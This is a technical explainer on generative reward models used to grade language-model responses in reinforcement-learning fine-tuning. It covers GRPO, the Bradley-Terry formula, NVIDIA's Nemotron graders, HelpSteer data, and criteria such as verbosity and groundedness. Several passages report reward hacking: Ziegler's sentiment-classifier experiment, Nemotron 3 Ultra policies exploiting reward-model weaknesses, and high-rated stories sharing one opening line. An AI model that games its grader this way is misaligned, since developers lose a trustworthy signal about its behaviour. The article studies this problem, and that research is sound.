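# Generative reward models as automated graders for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

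## How a language model is fine-tuned, and what a reward adds

A generative reward model is a language model that grades another language model's responses by writing an assessment that ends with a score or a preference. Reinforcement learning can then use the grade to train the other model. Developers use such graders for qualities that no formula captures well, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked, whether it is too long, and whether a document supplied with the question supports its claims. Training a model this way is one form of fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Most fine-tuning starts with a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses.

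### The language model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model this way. Given a user's prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y, written π(y | x). A chatbot answers by sampling from this distribution one token at a time, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

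In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and an action is a response.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to possible continuations of a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Before fine-tuning, a model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. After fine-tuning, it will probably answer that the capital is Paris.

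### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs pairs of a prompt and a good response to it. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the good response becomes more probable, and it does this by lowering a loss, the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the example response, yₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) converts losses back into probabilities for the correct token, with a loss of 2.3 giving about 0.10 and a loss of 1.8 giving about 0.165. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

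Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires a response worth copying for every training prompt. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing such responses, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Since then, models have largely replaced people as the source of these examples. According to Lambert, large sets of model-written responses now work best on most tasks, and around a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point. Model-written examples are cheaper, but the model being trained still learns from whatever the other model wrote.

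The loss also compares the model's probabilities with only one particular text, so a harmless synonym and a wrong date both count simply as tokens that differ from the example. Every example is a good one, so nothing in the data marks a response as bad. Ouyang and colleagues found a gap between the loss and what people wanted. When they trained for 16 passes through the data, the loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after the first pass, yet further passes kept improving both human ratings and the scores of their reward model.

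### The reward and the penalty

Reinforcement learning does away with the example response. It needs prompts, and it needs a grader, meaning anything that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts without any human-written answers to them. The policy writes the answers itself, and training looks for the policy that maximises

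E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols stand for the following:

- r(x, y) is the reward, the number that the grader returns for response y to prompt x.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over the responses that the policy writes to them.
- π is the policy, and π₀ is the starting model, a frozen copy that training leaves alone. It is usually the model that came out of SFT.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions agree.
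- β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this penalty to each response by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty lowers the reward for that response by about 0.23 points.

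Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalising the policy as it moves away from the original model. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the grader learned from, because the grader's scores can be badly wrong on other kinds. In their experiments on writing style, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. They showed the trade-off in a controlled test that used a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no written reasoning, as the grader. This model was a classifier of Amazon reviews that scored how positive a text sounded. The further they let the policy drift, the higher the reward climbed and the less natural the text became, an early case of what researchers call reward hacking.

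Lambert reports that many projects that train reasoning models omit the penalty entirely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, omits it when training a model to solve mathematical problems with tools. The grader is a rule-based program that checks the answer. This probably matters because such a check, unlike a grader trained on examples, stays about as valid however far the policy moves.

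### From a grade to an update

The objective says what to maximise but not how. The usual method is the policy gradient, and its loop is short. The policy samples a response, the grader scores it, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make that response more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, writes the update as the product of two factors:

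change in parameters ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) makes response y more probable. The number A measures how good the response was. Training moves the parameters along the gradient if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability π times its reward r. Only π depends on the policy's parameters, and its gradient equals π · ∇ log π. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average of r · ∇ log π over the policy's responses, which can be estimated from a sample. This formula doesn't include the grader's derivative, so the grader can be a program, a person, or another language model that writes a page of criticism before giving a mark, as long as the final grade is a number.

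SFT also follows the gradient ∇ log π(y | x), but its text comes from outside the model and always carries a positive weight. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text and the weight can be negative, so the model also receives evidence about what to avoid. The signal is coarser, however, because the usual reward does not show which sentence earned it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this reward, called an outcome reward, as zero at every token until the last, which carries one number for the whole response.

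### The advantage in GRPO

Raw rewards work poorly as weights because they can all be positive. If a grader marks out of ten and gives nearly everything between 6 and 8, the update makes weak responses more likely along with strong ones. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score expected for that prompt. A fixed baseline leaves the update unchanged on average and makes it much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the response did than expected.

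Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second model to predict the baseline, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with something cheaper, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For response i in a group of n, the advantage is

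Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. A few invented groups of four responses show how the formula behaves:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 7.1, 7.0, 7.0, 6.9 | 7 | 0.07 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
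| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The model learns nothing from the last group, since all four responses did equally well. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The first two groups are a bigger problem, because a spread of four points and a spread of two tenths of a point produce identical advantages. A difference that may be only grader noise therefore changes the policy as much as a large, obvious one. Lambert notes the same bias for questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. One proposed variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it gives less weight to hard questions that only one sample in the group answered correctly, and the policy may learn the most from those.

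In the original experiment, *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 responses to each and set β to 0.04. The grader was a trained reward model that returned numbers. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after reinforcement learning.

### Answers a program can check, and answers it cannot

For some tasks the grader can be a few lines of code. In an example from Lambert, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77 and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. If the request is for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs unit tests, which check the function's output on inputs with known results. It returns 1 if every result is right, so any correct function passes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty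 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward for mathematics as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Another of Lambert's prompts is a request to explain opportunity cost. A good answer is clear, accurate, complete and useful to the person who asked. Thousands of quite different paragraphs would qualify, and there is no correct string to compare them with or test to run on them. Before 2019, much work on summarisation and translation used formulas that rewarded word overlap with a reference text. Ziegler and colleagues began by observing that, for many tasks, such programmed rewards are poor proxies for the real goal.

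Open-ended requests are common. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that customers sent to early InstructGPT models, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Some requests are only partly open-ended. If a user asks for an explanation in two paragraphs, a program can count the paragraphs, but a person or a model has to judge the explanation.

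That judge has to learn from people, who don't always agree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts, where chance would give 25%. So a learned grader approximates a target that people only partly agree on, while the checker for the prime-number question has an exact target.

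### How the three stages came together, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were among the first to train a language model against a learned model of human judgement. They showed labellers four candidate texts at a time and asked for the best one. They had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, whereas comparisons were easier and, in synthetic tests, almost as informative. They used the choices to train a scalar reward model, which was the language model with a new final layer that output one number. They then used PPO to train the policy to increase that number, with the KL penalty. The labellers did not write example answers for the policy to learn from.

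A model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons produced restyled text that human judges preferred to the starting model's in 86 to 88% of cases. Summarisation used 60,000 comparisons, but the policy mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because copying is a safe way to be accurate and some labellers used copying as a quick check on accuracy.

InstructGPT put SFT first and set the order of steps that later work followed. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the SFT model against this reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original SFT model. Labellers preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those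 of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Later training recipes added stages and combined different kinds of graders. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training R1, the reasoning model it released in 2025, with a round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

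## What makes a reward model generative, and how one is trained

Scalar reward models, such as the one used to train InstructGPT, were the standard way to turn preferences into a reward before generative reward models appeared. Researchers still compare new graders with scalar ones.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A scalar reward model gives each response a score, r(x, y), and learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a label marks the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the labels. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the probability that response y₁ wins against response y₂ as

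p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l is the score of the other.

Suppose the model scores two responses 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the first response an 82% chance of being preferred. If the label marks the first response as better, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If it marks the second as better, the loss is 1.70 and training moves the scores strongly towards the opposite order.

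Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would fit the label equally well. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score such as −14.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway. A developer also can't tell from the score alone whether the response lost points for a factual error or for its length, which is more of a problem.

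### Grading by generating text

A generative reward model produces its grade the way any language model produces an answer, by predicting tokens. It takes three common forms.

The simplest form generates only a verdict. The prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled A and B, and the question of which is better, and the grade is the probability that the next token is "A" or "B". Developers train this form by SFT on the correct letter. Mahan and colleagues show that its output can be converted into a scalar reward. If A is the policy's response, B is a fixed reference response, and p is the probability of "A", the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)). This difference is used as the reward, so a probability of 0.7 becomes a reward of about 0.85.

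Another form writes an assessment of a single response and then a score, such as 4 out of 5. Because the assessment comes first, mistakes noted in it can affect the score.

In a written comparison, the grader receives two responses, writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and ends with a verdict. Because the text is sampled, the same pair can produce different verdicts on different runs. Developers can run the grader many times, generating a full written assessment for each vote, and use the share of votes for a response as the probability that it is better. If 24 of 32 votes favor response A, that probability is 0.75.

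An LLM judge can use the same prompts and produce the same kinds of output as a generative reward model, but it has not been trained on preference labels to be a reward model. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which this training changed the model's choice. The user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other is a sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins. The LLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, chose the longer response for its detail. After training as a generative reward model, the same model chose the shorter one because the user had asked for two species.

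### From verifiers to reasoning reward models, 2024 to 2025

Two papers developed the idea at about the same time in 2024. According to Mahan and colleagues, *Generative Verifiers* used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write out a check of a mathematical solution, and this training required full reference solutions. *Generative Reward Models* applied written grading to general preferences, where the data record which response was preferred but contain no written assessments to imitate.

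Mahan and colleagues trained the grader on assessments it wrote itself. They sampled assessments from the model and checked whether each one ended in the correct verdict. Their first method fine-tuned the model with SFT on only the successful assessments. This barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 67.4%, against 67.75% for the untrained model. Their second method paired assessments that reached the right verdict with ones that reached the wrong verdict, and applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better text of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, apparently because the training included failed assessments. That is about level with a scalar model trained on the same data.

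In 2025 the field moved to training the grader itself with reinforcement learning. According to *RLBFF*, two graders from that year, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, write criteria suited to the prompt and then grade the responses against them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what had by then become the usual method. The grader writes several assessments of the same pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. Although helpfulness has no answer key, the label lets a program check the grader's verdict as easily as the answer to the prime-number problem.

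### The grader for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025) describes a full-scale version of such a grader, used to train an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters. NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a much larger open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on batches of 128 prompts, sampling eight assessments for each.

The grader receives the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate responses. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. Finally, it gives a ranking score from 1 to 6, where 1 means response 1 is far superior and 6 means response 2 is.

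Much of the training data came from HelpSteer3, a public collection from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected its 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged science and programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a six-option scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped pairs on which those three were still far apart, so the grader learns from cases on which people can agree. Agreement in the finished data is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the team attributes partly to this filtering. NVIDIA added comparisons from the public Chatbot Arena site and a set of synthetic safety examples, and presented every pair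 in both orders so that the grader would not learn to favour a position.

The training reward measures how far the grader's numbers are from the labels:

R = −10 · F − |h₁ − h₁*| − |h₂ − h₂*| − |k − k*|

Here h₁ and h₂ are the grader's helpfulness scores, k is its ranking, and the starred symbols are the correct values from the data. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The best possible reward is zero.

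Suppose the labels give response 1 a helpfulness of 4 and response 2 a helpfulness of 2, with a ranking of 2. Four invented outputs would earn these rewards, and GRPO would turn them into these advantages:

| Grader's output | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0 | +1.17 |
| Right winner, overstated | 5 and 2 | 1 | −1 − 0 − 1 = −2 | +0.65 |
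| Wrong winner | 3 and 4 | 5 | −1 − 2 − 3 = −6 | −0.39 |
| Exact match, broken format | 4 and 2 | 2 | −10 | −1.43 |

This reward favours the more exact of the first two outputs, which a simple right-or-wrong reward would treat alike. Because the format penalty is so large, one malformed output in the group removes most of the penalty for the wrong verdict, whose advantage would otherwise be −1.34. This probably matters only early in training, before the grader has learned the format.

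NVIDIA reports that the grader's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test set rose steadily during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same starting model and output format to train another policy. Turning these pairwise scores into one reward per response takes further steps, which are part of policy training.

### Grading by principles that the developer chooses

The Nano grader applies a single, general standard of helpfulness, so a developer who wants the policy to behave differently on one topic has to collect new labels and retrain the grader. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's grader also receives written principles and judges responses by them. NVIDIA used these principles to steer the policy on safety and on questions about its own identity. It trained this grader from the same Qwen3 model, using the method from *RLBFF*.

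*RLBFF* builds its training data from comments that annotators wrote about individual responses. A language model reads each comment and extracts principles with a yes-or-no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "includes inline comments: no". It must quote the words in the comment that support the answer, and a program discards the principle if the quotation doesn't match the comment. The team dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response satisfied only partly. They then kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the same response had written something similar, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases.

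The team chose yes-or-no answers because people calibrate longer scales differently. Two annotators may agree that a response is concise but disagree about whether it rates a 3 or a 4.

NVIDIA also gave the grader a larger role in Super than in Nano, where it graded only a separate stage of training on human preferences. In Super, it graded responses throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, alongside the automatic checks for mathematics and code, and again in a final stage on preferences. NVIDIA's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)* lists a small KL penalty of 0.0001 for the final stage and none for the earlier ones. According to the page, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from losing what it had already learned.

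*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Having the reward model write out its reasoning reduced this, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA responded by adding training data and training a new reward model from the SFT version of Ultra itself.

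If the developer supplies several principles, the Ultra grader produces two scores and a ranking for each one, followed by an overall judgement. Only the overall scores serve as the reward. Without principles, it grades general helpfulness and quality. After each round of training, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then collected data aimed at them. By supplying new principles, the team could direct the same grader at those weaknesses without retraining it. This process produced a specialised "chat teacher". The final Ultra model learned from it and from teachers for other subjects, so the grader shaped the released model only indirectly.

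### Right verdicts that rest on wrong assessments

The reward in *Nemotron 3 Nano* depends on three numbers and the format, not on whether the written assessment is true. This kind of omission does little damage in mathematics, because bad steps seldom lead to the correct number. But a comparison has only two possible winners, so a grader that guesses will be right half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The grader wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A verdict-only reward gives the grader's assessment full credit, so training makes the whole output more likely, including the false statement that both answers were correct.

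To see how common this is, the team compared the assessments of several models with comments by human annotators in HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed assessment was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both LLM judges, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a trained generative grader. An assessment counted as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro found too little overlap between it and the human comment, so one that identified a real fault the annotator had missed would also count as flawed. On 49 examples that the team labelled by hand, this measure was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for simply asking Gemini whether an assessment was correct.

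The team then built the human comments into the grader's training reward:

- An output in an invalid format earns −1.
- A wrong verdict earns 0, whatever the assessment contains.
- A right verdict earns 1.
- A right verdict whose assessment matches the human comment earns 1 + λ, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

A language model decides whether an assessment matches by extracting the main points of both texts and computing an F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the grader found. The assessment matches if F1 is above 0.5. For example, if the human made two points and the grader made three, including both of the human's, the shares are 2/3 and 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the grader's three points included only one of the human's, F1 would be 0.4 and the assessment would get no bonus.

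Few datasets include human comments, so the team trained a scalar reward model to predict this reward for examples without them. It reads the generative model's assessment and outputs a single number. The team had to keep updating it because the grader's writing style changed during training, which made the predictions less accurate. Using the bonus where comments existed and a verdict-only reward elsewhere gave worse results than ignoring the comments.

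The method raised the 7-billion-parameter grader's mean accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the mean of its seven scores.) The effect on a policy was larger. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, one with the new grader and one with a grader trained on verdicts alone. Four LLM judges then compared their answers, and on average the first copy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. All four judges favoured the first copy, by margins of about 5 to 23 points. Its answers were shorter, so length does not explain the result.

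### Do generative graders generalise better than scalar ones?

*Nemotron 3 Nano* says it uses a generative reward model because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce reward hacking. It cites earlier papers for this claim and describes no test of its own. Mahan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained scalar and generative graders from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate collection of pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety.

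After training on general instructions, the scalar and the best generative graders did about equally well on held-out pairs, at 73 to 74%. On RewardBench, the grader that wrote assessments scored 81.9% and the verdict-token grader 78.9%, both ahead of the scalar model. After training on mathematics, code and logic, the scalar model was slightly better on held-out pairs, at about 94% against 90.2%, but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning problems. On those problems, the grader that wrote assessments scored 87.2%, while the verdict-token grader scored 70.8%, below the untrained LLM judge's 76.6%. It seems that the written reasoning transferred to new problems and that a generative format without reasoning was not enough.

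Two features of the experiment weaken this. Every generative score is a majority vote over 32 samples. In the first comparison, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, which is more than the lead of written assessments over verdict tokens. In the second, it added 4.9 points, but the lead was 16 points. The benchmark is also flawed, because according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct answers to its mathematics problems are formatted differently from the incorrect ones. A grader that favors one format could therefore score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

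RewardBench 2, its successor, gives a less flattering picture of generative graders. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested many graders on it and on six other sets:

| Grader | Kind | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | scalar | 8 billion | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM | scalar | 70 billion | 80.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained on human comments | generative | 7 billion | 57.6% | 63.4% |
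| RM-R1 | generative | 32 billion | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Trained on human comments | generative | 32 billion | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | undisclosed | 83.4% | 74.6% |

On RewardBench 2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters beat generative graders four times its size. Over all seven sets, the best 32-billion-parameter generative grader beat every scalar model, although it had trained on HelpSteer3 and one of the seven sets was the held-out part of that dataset. The team concludes that generative graders gain more from size than scalar models do. That may be right, but the graders in the table also differ in their starting models and training data, which could also explain the pattern.

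The general claim is therefore too strong. There is good evidence that written reasoning helped one small model grade unfamiliar kinds of problems, but little evidence that a generative grader will beat a well-trained scalar one on any given test.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose graders by their accuracy on benchmarks like these. Each item has a prompt and a better and a worse response, and the score is the share of items on which the grader identifies the better one. The original RewardBench is close to its ceiling, with the best models above 95%, so *HelpSteer3-Preference* recommends RM-Bench, on which the best earlier model had reached only 70.1%. JudgeBench is another harder test. Reported scores on both rose quickly in 2025:

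| Reward models from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| *RLBFF* | 86.2% | 81.4% |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* adds that training generative graders on the same data improved performance further. Both benchmarks mainly test whether a grader can identify correct answers. *RLBFF* had to create its own test, PrincipleBench, to measure whether a grader detects flaws such as repetition, irrelevant material and awkward phrasing. A high score on RM-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a grader can judge conciseness.

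A second limitation is that a benchmark's responses are fixed, while a policy produces new kinds of response as it trains. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested how much this matters in creative writing. They needed a standard of quality they could consult thousands of times, so they trained a 32-billion-parameter grader on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. This grader agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label the training data for smaller generative graders, which had from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

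The smaller graders were either "Thinking" graders, which learned through GRPO to write their reasoning before a verdict, or "Answer-Only" graders, which learned through SFT to give only the verdict. The team used each grader to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the grader picks one, and training makes that story more probable relative to the other. The updated policy then writes new stories, and the process repeats.

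Thinking graders agreed with the reference more often at every size, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with an Answer-Only grader reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points of Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. On the usual scale, that means winning about two in three comparisons. The team could rule out chance variation in the match results for five of the eight differences. Policies trained with Thinking graders also lost more quality after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with Answer-Only graders.

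The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of a single Thinking grader. The checkpoint from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300, even though it agreed with the reference on fewer pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

These results do not show that written reasoning makes a grader worse, because the two types of grader also differed in training method. The reference was also an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the preferences of the Answer-Only graders. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42, nearly an even split. Stories also received high ratings despite an obvious defect. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy at its peak began with the same line.

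Grader size had a clearer effect. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only grader with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak Elo of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1488 to 1719. This fits NVIDIA's decision to build a larger grader for Ultra. Training the grader also helped. Policies trained with specially trained graders reached higher peaks than those trained with LLM judges of the same size that had not been trained to grade.

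Accuracy is still somewhat useful for choosing a grader. In the experiment with human comments, the grader that was two points more accurate also trained the better policy. But the two graders in that experiment shared a format and a training method, while the reversals in creative writing appeared between different types of grader and between checkpoints only three points apart. A developer can probably use a benchmark to rule out a poor grader, but to choose between two good ones, it would be better to train a small policy with each and compare the results, preferably with human readers judging.

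## Helpfulness, conciseness, verbosity and groundedness as grading criteria

The graders described so far mostly judge helpfulness or overall quality. A developer may also want to reward narrower properties. For example, a model that answers questions about documents may need to be brief and keep to what the documents contain. Developers need to define each criterion carefully, because they can easily reward a similar property by mistake and because the grader needs different input texts for each one.

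| Criterion | Question for the grader | Texts the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How well does the response do what the user asked and needs? | Request, response |
| Verbosity | How much text and detail does the response have relative to what the user asked? | Request, response |
| Conciseness | Does the response convey the needed content without unnecessary words? | Request, response |
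| Groundedness | Does the source text support the claims in the response? | Response, source text |

In a conversation, the request includes the earlier turns. A groundedness grader may also need to read the request to interpret a short answer such as "No".

### Length, verbosity and conciseness

Verbosity depends on the request as well as the length of the response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) told annotators for *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's public dataset of rated responses, that two responses of exactly the same length could earn different verbosity ratings. One example in their guidelines supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. On a scale from 0 to 4, the answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" is just as correct but gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for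 helpfulness.

Suppose someone who has never filed a tax return asks for complete instructions. A grader that counted words would penalise a 1,200-word answer for its length, even though its verbosity may be only average for such a request and it is concise if the reader needs every step.

Verbosity is also different from a lack of conciseness. The highest verbosity rating in *HelpSteer2* covers responses that are long because of repetition or because of "rich and insightful detail". Repetition always makes a response less concise, but detail does so only if the user didn't need it. The guidelines also allow a wrong answer to count as fully succinct. A concise answer has to contain the needed content, so a low verbosity rating does not establish conciseness.

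### Groundedness, truth and relevance

Suppose a user supplies a museum leaflet and asks when the museum opens on Sundays. The leaflet gives the Sunday opening time as noon and the founding year as 1921. The year is right, but the leaflet is out of date and the museum now opens at 11. Five invented responses show how the properties come apart:

| Response | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? | Does it answer the question? |
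|---|---|---|---|
| "At noon." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "At 11." | No, the leaflet contradicts it | Yes | Yes |
| "The number 12 bus stops outside." | No, the leaflet doesn't mention it | Yes | No |
| "The museum opened in 1921." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | It makes no claim to check | – | No |

A faithful summary of the leaflet would have the same problem as the first response, since it would be grounded but partly false. A grader that sees only the leaflet and the response cannot detect the error. The *HelpSteer2* guidelines handle this under correctness, with a checkbox for responses that fail to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt. A response can sometimes be both grounded and true if it names its source, as in "The leaflet gives noon as the opening time."

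The second and third responses are both ungrounded, but in different ways. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators label claims as inconsistent if the source contradicts them and unverifiable if the source doesn't mention them. They made an exception for common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels. Without such an exception, a grader would penalise almost any explanation that adds a connecting remark.

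Refusals are hard to score for groundedness. If groundedness is the share of claims that the source supports, a response without claims scores 0 divided by 0. A developer who sets this to 1 gives refusals full marks. That may suit a test that only checks for invented facts, but a refusal is useless when the source contains an answer. The *HelpSteer2* guidelines include a sensible rule for tasks that need internet access the model may not have. A response that declines for that reason should rate higher than one that makes up facts, but the rule doesn't treat refusals as good answers in general.

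### How people rated five attributes in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

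| Attribute | From 0 to 4 | Agreement, early | Agreement, final | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | From missing what the user wanted to fully meeting it | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | From entirely wrong to accurate and complete | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | From incomprehensible to clear and consistent | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | From language for children to language for experts | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
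| Verbosity | From as short as possible to wordy or very detailed | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

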